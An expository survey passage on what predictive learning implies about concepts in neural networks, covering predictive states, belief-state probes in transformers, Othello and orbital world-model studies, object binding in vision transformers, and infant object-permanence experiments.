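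A learner that predicts futures of every length may need to distinguish situations that it could merge if it forecast only one move. For example, suppose a counter moves along a row of five positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, except that it can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next moves, so a learner that had to forecast only one move could merge them. But the counter can move left twice in a row from position 3 and only once from position 2, so a learner that forecasts two moves has to tell those positions apart. Shalizi and Crutchfield accept that simpler states would do for forecasts of limited length, and that theirs are optimal only for the hardest job, predicting futures of all lengths.

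Most networks train only on the next symbol, but a network that carries forward only a running state still cannot settle for the simpler states. If it merges positions 2 and 3, it will lack the information to predict the symbol that follows the next step left. Such a network can, however, forget everything except the predictive state. If histories u and v give the same probabilities for every future, they do so for futures that begin with a particular symbol a, so u-then-a and v-then-a are equivalent as well. The discarded details are therefore never needed for later predictions. It is less obvious that a transformer must keep the distinction anywhere, because it can look back at all the earlier symbols within its window and work out the position afresh each time.

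Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem also assumes that the exact probabilities are known and don't change over time, which is close to assuming Hume's Uniformity Principle. The probabilist Frank Knight proved a version in 1975 that lets the probabilities change, but it still assumes that the true ones are known. A learner has to estimate them from a finite sample, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that estimation as before.

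### Why "causal state" is a misleading name

Most of the literature calls predictive states "causal states", a term that Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. Despite the name, the definition is about prediction and doesn't establish causation. A falling barometer and a steady one belong to different predictive states because rain is more likely after the first, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. The definition compares only histories that occurred without intervention, so it doesn't cover what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

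Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledged this, claiming causality only in what they called Hume's weak sense, where one kind of event regularly follows another. Shalizi, who was Crutchfield's student, is blunter in his notes *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), where he prefers the word "predictive". He counts at least six independent inventions of the idea, the earliest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s as a basis for causal explanation. He also recommends work by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, who found that sorting situations by what interventions on them would do almost always gives coarser classes than sorting them for prediction. In the barometer example, a forecaster has to separate the two readings, but someone who wants to change the weather can ignore them.

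### Belief states inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these distinctions inside trained networks. They generated strings with small hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few internal states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities. They trained the networks on the symbols alone.

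An ideal observer who knew how the generator worked would still not know which state it was in. The best the observer could do is keep a probability for each hidden state and revise the list after every symbol. This list is a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that a network believes anything. If η is the current list and the symbol x arrives, the new list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of emitting x while moving from one to the other. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the long run the belief states correspond to the predictive states of the string.

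One of their generators has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief state is then three probabilities that sum to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. The points an ideal observer would pass through form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the generator's strings, recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every input, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the triangle. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of the fitting.

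A second generator is a better test of whether training on the next symbol preserves distinctions that matter only later. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they were the same and 1 if they were different. Once an observer has worked out where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give identical forecasts for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of these states were. The distances matched those between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, and those between the next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions that it did not immediately need. No single layer represented the belief states well, however, and the map worked only when it used all the layers together.

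The theorem doesn't explain why a linear probe can read the belief states. A transformer with weights set by hand solves the same task perfectly without representing them linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation. The finding that training produced one is empirical. On the four grades of having a concept, the result shows that the information is present and decodable. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information to update its forecasts. Their generators also had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For ordinary language, the belief states would have more dimensions than the network has numbers to hold them, so any representation would have to be compressed and would lose some information.

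Later experiments extended the finding to other sources and architectures. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) used strings whose most compact description borrows the mathematics of quantum systems, although the strings and the networks are ordinary. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a running state, both learned to represent the states in that description. These states fitted the networks' activity much better than a conventional approximation based on a finite stretch of the past, and networks with random weights showed no such structure.

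*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) represents each history as a vector from which one can calculate all the forecasts, so histories with nearby vectors must lead to similar forecasts. Histories can therefore be more or less alike, not only the same or different. Counting shared classes, as in Watanabe's theorem, gave no such degrees of difference. A slightly chalky ball is close to a clean one if nearly the same things happen to it next. The weight of each difference comes from the statistics of the data, which the learner must already have picked up.

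### Same board, different board

In a game where both players can see everything, the position on the board determines the probabilities of all later moves. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states for Othello transcripts are therefore the board positions. Earlier researchers had decoded the board from networks trained on such transcripts.

The small new tasks that Vafa and colleagues gave their networks test whether a network also relies on the board. The method is called an inductive bias probe, but it is not a probe in the usual sense, because it retrains the whole network instead of reading a frozen one. They assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network briefly on 100 labelled examples and record its answers m(x) on other transcripts. They do this 100 times with fresh labels. Two averages summarise the answers:

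- respecting state = how often m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board
- distinguishing state = 1 − how often m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different boards

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. A network needs to do well on both, since one that always answered 0 would respect every state and distinguish none. For Othello, they used only openings that rearranged the same ten moves, so that a network couldn't score well just by checking whether two games contained the same moves. They ran the same test on the row of five positions, which they call a lattice. In each cell below, the left number is for a network starting from random weights and the right number is for one already trained to predict sequences.

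| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

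On the lattice, training on prediction helped all five networks treat the same position the same way, and helped all but the transformer tell positions apart. The transformer did worst, which makes sense because the other four carry a running state from symbol to symbol, and the theoretical argument is tightest for such networks. But scores fell as Vafa and colleagues lengthened the row from two positions to five, which gives little reason to expect good results in a space as large as a room.

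On Othello, training made four of the five networks better at treating identical boards as the same, but made all five worse at distinguishing different boards. This is roughly the reverse of what the theorem suggests, since it requires only that different situations be distinguished. Part of the decline is an artefact of the starting point. An untrained RNN scores 0.99 for distinguishing boards because it treats nearly everything as different, including most pairs of identical boards. This doesn't explain the transformer's decline, because the transformer didn't get any better at treating identical boards as the same.

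The networks tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards, every network gave the same answer more often if both boards had the same legal moves. When they trained networks to output the full board, the boards that the networks got wrong often still had exactly the right legal moves.

This is not a clear counterexample to the inference that a trained network will draw a distinction if optimal prediction requires it. The Othello networks were not optimal predictors, since about one in ten of their top predictions was an illegal move. On the lattice every top prediction was legal, but a network that always predicted "stay" would also have scored 100%, because staying put is legal everywhere. Neither figure shows that the networks predicted well enough for the theorem to apply to them.

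The networks may also have represented the distinctions where the new task could not easily use them. In Shai and colleagues' experiment with the three bits, the final layer had dropped differences that the next symbol didn't depend on. A new task that builds on an Othello network's final layer might likewise not have access to some differences between boards, even if earlier layers still separate them. On this reading, the network represents the board but does not use it to generalise. That would still be a serious limitation, because networks that scored better on the two measures were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which colour has more pieces.

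### Orbits without forces

The study of planetary motion raises the same issue in a starker form. Vafa and colleagues' transformer, with 109 million weights and 20 billion tokens of training data, predicted orbits almost perfectly and yet implied nonsensical laws of force, such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is the mass of the planet. This has no distance in it and no mass of the sun. A comparison method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data, so the task was not impossible.

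A model can predict orbits so well and still imply such a law because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's place on it can continue the curve without considering what pulls the planet. For a sun of known mass, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its velocity and the force per unit of mass, and its position and velocity determine the ellipse. A description in terms of ellipses therefore separates the same histories as one in terms of position, velocity and force. The theorem about predictive states determines which histories a perfect predictor must separate, but not which quantities it uses to describe them, so a network could get every state right without computing a force.

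The planet's own mass is a further obstacle. In these simulations, planets are so much lighter than their sun that a heavier planet would follow almost the same path. Two histories that differ only in the planet's mass are therefore in nearly the same predictive state, although the forces differ. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true values from each test orbit, which should determine the masses and leave only the distance to work out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. It implied that force is proportional to m₁/eʳ, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

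There may also be a more mundane reason. An R² of 0.9999 allows errors of 1% of the typical spread in positions. The simulated planets orbited at up to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so an error that hardly affects the overall score could be large for a planet close to the sun, where the force changes fastest.

Two replies in 2026 recovered something much closer to Newton. Liu and colleagues, whose transformer represented forces almost perfectly when it could look back over only two positions, traced part of the failure to the original study's 7,000 bins, which leave a network to learn from examples which positions are close together. In small experiments with a point that swings back and forth, they found that the shortfall in the network's map of space followed

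1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With plain coordinates and some noise in the training inputs, networks predicted better than with bins at every size of training set they tried. With a long window, though, they still settled on ellipses. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and they suspect that only the Newtonian kind would carry over to situations unlike the training data. They did not test that suspicion.

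In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to this measurement because training a network further to test what it has learned can overwrite what it learned. They repeated the orbital experiment but froze the network and fitted a linear probe to it. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the network after full retraining and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained the correct 1/r² term, plus a remainder.

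They also found a likely mechanism. By their reconstruction, every sun in the retraining data had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error without tracking much of the motion. Its encoding of speed and distance from the sun weakened, while its encoding of mass stayed intact. Retraining can also mislead in the other direction. After retraining, a network that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova appeared to encode the supernova's internal energy, with a correlation of 0.71, although a linear probe on the frozen network found almost no trace of it.

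This is good evidence that the original study underestimated what the network contained. But it doesn't show that the network had Newton's law, because the probe's forces were still off by about 25% on average, and someone who already knew what a force is had to train the probe. It also doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who deliberately retrained the network because people use such models by adapting them to new tasks. If the information is there but a little further training destroys it, the network had it at the second of the four grades but perhaps not at the fourth.

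These experiments all used small networks trained only on orbits. They test how much of Newton's law a network learns from motion alone, and do not show a limit on what current AI can do. General-purpose models of 2026 solve hard problems in physics, but their training data also included textbooks that state the law.

### From a perfect predictor to a trained one

Training rewards a distinction in proportion to the error it removes, not for being necessary. In the golden mean process, the reward is a quarter of a bit per symbol, which is easy to detect. But suppose that a scratch on the ball matters in only one film in 10,000, where it settles what would otherwise be a coin toss. A learner that treats scratched and unscratched balls alike then loses an average of one ten-thousandth of a bit per film. By Marty and colleagues' accounting, a rule that takes 20 extra bits to describe would recover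 those bits only after 200,000 films. A learner can therefore predict very well while ignoring the scratch more or less indefinitely, although perfect prediction requires noticing it.

The theorem is also silent about histories that never occur in the data, where two perfect predictors may disagree. This is where most of the interest in concepts lies, since a learner with a concept of sameness should be able to apply it to things it has not met. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) is explicit about this. In its task, everything that matters for prediction in a given context is how strongly the evidence so far favours a hidden common cause, which one can write as the log-odds

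λ = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the cause is present. Two histories with the same λ are the same situation. The theory of ideal prediction gives a reason to expect a trained transformer to track this number, but no reason to expect it to do so for sequences left out of training. For that, the paper relies on a hypothesis about the architecture, namely that transformers represent similar states in similar ways and can therefore extend what they have learned to new cases. Whatever a network does with new cases thus depends on its inductive bias, even if its training data pinned down every predictive state.

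A predictive state is a state of the whole scene. If three balls can each be in any of ten places, there are 1,000 arrangements, and a perfect predictor may have to tell all of them apart. It could use a single list of 1,000 situations, with no entry tied to a particular ball, or it could keep a separate record of which of the ten places each ball is in. Both satisfy the theorem, but only the separate records contain anything like an object.

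## Grouping parts into one object

To keep a separate record for each of three balls, a learner has to work out which parts of the picture belong to which ball. Grouping features or image regions into one object is called binding. No pixel in the picture is labeled with the object it belongs to.

### What a list of features leaves out

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains four features: red, blue, square and circle. So does a picture of a blue square and a red circle, and a learner that only lists features can't tell the two apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, contrast this list, the feature code, with an object code, which records whether each possible combination is in the picture:

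| Picture | Red, blue, square, circle | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. Huang and colleagues measure binding by how many bits of uncertainty about the object code a representation removes. Their main test pictures each contained 18 objects, using six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. The object code, which specifies the combinations present, took 39.9 bits, and the feature code, which specifies only the features, took 7. A perfect list of features would therefore still leave about 33 bits of uncertainty about the combinations.

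A network could avoid the problem by having a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape. Eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 units instead of 16, and what the network learned about green squares would not carry over to green triangles. Separate units for colours and shapes are fewer and extend to new combinations, but objects that share a feature can then interfere with each other. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When the model attended to distractors instead of the target, they were mainly ones that shared a feature with the target.

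### Why the data do not single out the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no learner can discover the separate factors that vary in its data from the data alone, even when the factors are independent of each other. A learner therefore can't discover the balls from its films alone by looking for such factors.

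Take a red ball and a blue ball, each on its own track. Let z₁ and z₂ be their distances to the right of the middle, drawn independently from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on z₁² + z₂². Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent. Apart from scale, u₁ is the average position of the two balls and u₂ is the gap between them. A learner can therefore describe each picture by these two independent factors, and they will fit the data exactly as well as the positions of the two balls do, however many pictures it sees.

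The Gaussian case is the easiest to draw, but the theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a density. There are infinitely many ways to remix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one while the data stay the same. A representation that separates one set of factors therefore mixes up the other. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods designed to separate factors. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

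Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result allows a learner to succeed if its inductive bias suits the world, so the question is what that bias must contain.

### Assumptions that are enough

The two descriptions of the balls fit the data equally well, but they differ in how they relate to the picture. Changing z₁ alters only pixels that show the red ball, whereas changing u₁ moves both balls. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, built a theorem on this kind of difference. They describe a scene by "slots", one group of numbers per object, and make two assumptions about how the slots produce the picture:

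- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one slot.
- Irreducibility: the pixels of one object never divide into two groups that share no information.

Suppose a ball's slot holds two numbers, its horizontal and its vertical position. The left half of the ball depends on both numbers, and so does the right half, but the whole ball still takes only two numbers to describe, not four. Two separate balls do take four. The formal condition counts the independent numbers behind each group of pixels, as the rank of a matrix of derivatives, and requires that for any division of an object into parts S₁ and S₂,

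rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

The theorem applies to a network that encodes the scene reversibly, uses no more numbers than it takes to describe the scene, and draws each pixel from at most one slot. Each slot in such a network must capture exactly one real object. If one slot instead drew the left halves of two balls and another drew the right halves, each slot would need four numbers, for a total of eight, but four are enough to describe the scene. The slots could use fewer numbers by sharing them, but then some pixels would depend on two slots, which violates the last condition.

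The theorem holds even if the objects aren't statistically independent. Brady and colleagues point out that the presence of a coffee cup makes the presence of a table more likely, so a learner that grouped things that tend to occur together might count the cup and the table as one object.

The assumptions fail for reflections and translucent objects, where one pixel depends on two things, and along the edges where one object covers another. The theorem also applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and ordinary training may not produce one. Most slot-based networks in use have more capacity than the theorem allows, and in tests of three existing designs, the slots also held information about other objects.

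Later results loosen some of these limits. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which such networks also handle combinations of objects that were absent from training. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, let objects interact, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, provided that parts of the same object interact in a more complex way than parts of different objects. In one version, the numbers zᵢ and zⱼ of two different objects may affect the same pixel value f, but only if

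∂²f / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0

so moving one object doesn't change how the pixel responds to the other. A transformer trained with a penalty on interactions between slots separated the objects in simple artificial scenes about as well as networks with more specialised designs.

The assumption that the world consists of parts that affect mostly separate pixels is much closer to the concept of an object than a general preference for short descriptions is, even though none of these assumptions is about balls or colours. In these models, a designer put that assumption into the architecture or the objective.

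### Slots and patches

The best-known method for building slots into the architecture comes from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). The network first turns the picture into a grid of feature lists, then computes a weight for each slot at every location on the grid. It scales the weights at each location to add up to 1 across the slots, so if one slot gets most of the weight there, the others get little. The network then updates each slot with a weighted summary of the features and computes the weights again. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares this to k-means clustering, in which cluster centres and their members adjust to each other in turn. The designer builds in the assumption that a scene consists of a limited number of things, often seven, which compete for the parts of the picture, and training determines which parts go together.

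An ordinary vision transformer has no slots. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called its embedding, and adds a code for the patch's position. A picture of 518 by 518 pixels becomes 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each layer updates every patch's embedding with information from the other patches, using weights (called "attention") that depend on products of their embeddings. A ball may cover 30 patches, and nothing in the architecture marks those 30 as belonging together. Some cognitive scientists have doubted that such a network could bind parts into one object at all.

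### Reading "same object" from pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They froze several trained networks, took pairs of patches, and trained a probe to tell whether both patches lay within the same outline:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

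Here x and y are the two embeddings, W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other. A linear probe can only score each patch and add the scores. Suppose a network marks one ball's patches with +1 and another's with −1. The product is +1 for two patches from the same ball and −1 for two from different balls. The sum is +2 or −2 for the same ball and 0 for different balls, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. In the experiment, quadratic probes did much better than linear ones.

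The best result was 90.2%, for a network called DINOv2-Large. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a rule that always answers "different" already scores 72.6%, and the probe eliminated nearly two thirds of that rule's errors. Other networks of similar size did less well:

| Network | What its training rewards | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent outputs for different views of one picture | 90.2% |
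| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object in the picture | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with their captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |
| Always "different" | | 72.6% |

The masked autoencoder scored 76.3%, slightly worse than the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got from a crude rule with one learned number, a threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings.

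A high score might only mean that the network recognises kinds of things, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair must belong to different objects. To test this, the researchers gave DINOv2-Large a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Through the middle layers, the probe got better at telling which car a patch belonged to, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Only the position codes can separate identical patches, because without them both patches would start with the same numbers and go through the same operations. Information about position also became harder to decode in the late layers. So the middle layers encode something like numerical identity, in that they distinguish two cars that are exactly alike, and the later layers lose much of this distinction in favour of what kind of thing the objects are.

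They also took the part of each layer 18 embedding that the probe reads and shuffled it among the picture's patches. They then trained a simple reader to outline each object separately. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced that part of each patch's embedding with its average over the object's patches, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also raised the network's error on the main part of its training objective from 0.618 to 0.675.

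The rise in the network's own error is more informative than the probe's result, because researchers trained the probe specifically to outline objects. The rise suggests that the network itself uses the information the probe reads. But the shuffled part may contain more than binding, such as colour or texture, and shuffling these would also raise the error. Li and colleagues accept that cleanly separating features from binding is a simplification, and they don't claim to have shown that binding causes the better performance on other tasks.

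### What the training objective supplies

The large networks in the table have broadly the same architecture, so the architecture alone does not produce the binding signal. Li and colleagues conclude that training produces it, and that some training objectives produce it better than others. The networks also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

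If the objective is responsible, this result is a problem for the idea that prediction alone is enough. The masked autoencoder comes closest to a predictive learner, since it is trained to predict patches it has not been shown, and it had the weakest signal. The objectives that worked better all include some judgement about sameness. A person who writes a caption or a label has already picked out an object. DINOv2 needs no labels, but its training rewards consistent outputs for two different views that the designer knows come from the same picture, and such views often contain the same objects. Nobody wrote a rule about objects or wired in slots, but the objective has a little of the concept built in, though only a little, because it is the same for every picture and doesn't specify where any object begins or ends.

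Prediction works better when the network predicts motion. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, trained a network on internet videos to predict how the parts of a still picture might move. They then gave it a virtual poke, an instruction that one small spot moves in a certain direction, and had it predict the rest of the motion. They counted whatever moved with the spot over many different pokes as one object. This follows the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who found that infants treat things that move together as units. The network had no slots and was not trained on outlines. On a test of 500 pictures, it found such objects better than both an earlier DINO network and Segment Anything, a model trained on labelled outlines.

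Venkatesh and colleagues' test favours their network because it uses their own definition of an object. Segment Anything often outlines a shadow or the logo on a bottle, which is a mistake only if an object must be able to move separately. Even so, the result supports the claim in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) that grouping can arise purely from having to predict which parts of a scene will move together. A plausible reason for the contrast with the masked autoencoder is that a network can often fill in a hidden patch by continuing the texture next to it, but can't predict motion well without information about which parts are attached to each other. The designers' contribution was to choose motion as the thing to predict.

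### How far the grouping reaches

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used Li and colleagues' method to check this. For objects of similar size, Singal measured how the probability that the probe gives to "same object" depends on the distance d between two patches of one object. The results fit

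P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks to about 37% of its value every λ patches, leaving only the constant c at long distances. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on one large set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a value near one half means its output barely favors either answer for two ends of one object.

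The probe did worst on large objects, recognising only 61.6% of same-object pairs when the object covered 64 or more patches, compared with 97.5% when it covered two to four. This seems to be because large objects contain more distant pairs, since the curves of recognition rate against distance nearly coincide for objects of different sizes.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, than two of different classes, such as a dog and a chair. This gap stayed about the same after Singal matched the pairs for distance or for object size. With a simple measure of embedding similarity, the gap was only about five or six points. Singal therefore reads the floor as a weaker signal that tracks class. The evidence for this reading is thin, because it rests partly on the floor and the gap rising and falling together over four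 layers in each of two networks, a pattern Singal calls illustrative.

Some fading with distance is expected, since neighbouring patches look alike, and Singal does not present it as a new mechanism. Its size also depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across three probe types. But the pattern weakens the case for treating 90% accuracy as evidence of a concept of one object. A rule like "close together, or of the same kind" would produce much of that accuracy, yet it would split the two ends of a bus and merge two buses parked side by side. However, in one of Li and colleagues' pictures, the probe separated overlapping deer and linked disconnected regions of the same deer.

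In Singal's tests, partly covering an object did not weaken the grouping once object size was matched. But Huang and colleagues found that binding information in DINOv2-Large fell from 59% to 45% as they lowered the camera, which made objects in an artificial scene overlap more. These results can both be right because Singal tested whether the visible patches of a partly covered object were still grouped together, while Huang and colleagues tested whether a summary of the whole picture contained information about which combinations of features were in the scene.

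Built-in slots help with large objects, where Singal found the weakness, but not with small ones. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared Li and colleagues' probe on DINOv2 with networks that add slots to the same kind of features. Two patches counted as the same object if they went to the same slot. On large objects, the best slot network was right 75.4% of the time and the probe 71.1%, but on small objects the slot network was right 69.8% of the time and the probe 79.2%. The slots also discarded information. With seven slots, a simple classifier could name an object's category 49% of the time from that network's slot, but 61% of the time from the plain average of the patches assigned to it. So the built-in version of the concept, at least as engineers currently build it, isn't clearly better than the one that emerged.

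### Which grade this reaches

The binding information can be decoded, which is the second of the four grades, but how much is recovered depends on which of the model's representations is used. Many vision transformers produce a single summary of the whole picture as well as a representation of each patch. In DINOv2-Large, Huang and colleagues recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary and 92.2% from the full set of patches.

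Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found a larger difference. A probe had to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, both before and after the target changed. Probes given a summary or an average of a frozen network's patches succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, near the chance level of 2.8%. A probe that learned which patches to focus on succeeded 93.5% of the time. Averaging dilutes the target because a change that affects M of N patches moves the average by only M/N as much as it moves those patches.

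The evidence for use, the third grade, is weaker. Li and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests such use, but models that connect a vision transformer to a language model use only part of what the patches contain. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a picture except the objects a question was about, one such model's accuracy on questions about which objects were present rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy also rose when they left the picture unchanged and replaced only the embeddings of the background patches before these reached the language model, so the irrelevant objects were interfering after the vision transformer had processed the picture.

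There is some support for the fourth grade, applying the concept to unfamiliar content. Huang and colleagues tested their probes on sets of colours and shapes that the probes had not been trained on, and accuracy hardly changed. They also built a probe for the summary that used the same weights for "red" in every red object and for "square" in every square one. It did only 2.4 bits worse than a probe with separate weights for each combination. The network thus seems to encode combinations in a regular format that extends to new ones. But the test only required the probe to generalise, and did not require the network to do anything with a combination it had never met.

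## Recognising the same object over time

Binding picks out the objects in a single frame. To keep a separate record for each object, a learner also has to match objects across frames, which is hardest when some of them have been out of sight. Suppose two identical balls roll towards each other and disappear behind a screen, and then one rolls out on each side. Either the balls passed each other, or they collided and each came back out where it went in.

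The film may hardly distinguish these cases. When two balls of equal mass meet head-on and lose no energy, they exchange velocities:

v₁′ = v₂  and  v₂′ = v₁

So the ball that comes out on the right has the velocity of the ball that went in on the left, whether or not it is the same ball. The only visible difference is that after a collision both balls come out slightly early, by the time a ball takes to roll its own diameter. If the balls are alike in every way, which ball is which matters no more for prediction than the undetectable swap did. But suppose the camera recorded a crack in the left-hand ball before the ball turned over and hid it. To predict which ball will break when it hits the floor, a learner now has to work out which of the two that came out is the cracked one.

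Tests of this ability measure different things. Tracking is linking an object's visible appearances from frame to frame. Object permanence is treating an object as still existing while it is out of sight. In a video model, surprise is just the size of the prediction error when the next frames arrive. A model could track visible balls perfectly and retain no information about a ball once it goes behind a screen. Its prediction error could also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to objects, such as a change in the lighting.

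### What infants and chicks expect

Psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation test for infants, who can't report what they expect. An experimenter shows an infant two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, this suggests that the event violated the infant's expectations.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published the classic version in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had seen that full swing many times.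 Zhang and colleagues cite later evidence that infants represent hidden objects by three and a half months.

In 1995, Spelke and colleagues tested a case closer to the problem of the identical balls. Four-month-olds saw an object go behind one screen and an identical object come out from behind another, with nothing crossing the gap between them. When the experimenters removed the screens, the infants tended to look longer if there was only one object, as if they had expected two. In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested the opposite case, in which the objects looked different but their paths didn't show whether there was one object or two. A toy of one kind came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a toy of another kind came out from the other side. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if removing the screen revealed only one toy, but ten-month-olds did not, unless they had first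 seen both toys at once.

Young infants therefore seem to count objects by path before they count them by kind. However, Teresa Wilcox found that in simpler displays infants use differences in shape at four and a half months, though differences in colour only at around eleven months.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is innate. Spelke holds that infants have a core system for representing objects, whereas Jean Piaget thought that they develop object permanence gradually by acting on things. Some critics doubt that longer looking shows an expectation, because infants may just prefer some displays. Showing infants one event until they lose interest reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of visual experience, so even an early expectation could be learned.

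Researchers can control that experience from the start in newly hatched chicks. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers with screens for walls, so that the only objects they saw were virtual. In a 2013 experiment, chicks that had seen a single object from a narrow range of angles recognised it from new angles. In a later experiment by Wood, Spelke and colleagues, the object always jumped to another place while it was out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and no normal events, yet they behaved as if hidden objects stay where they disappeared, just like chicks raised with normal events.

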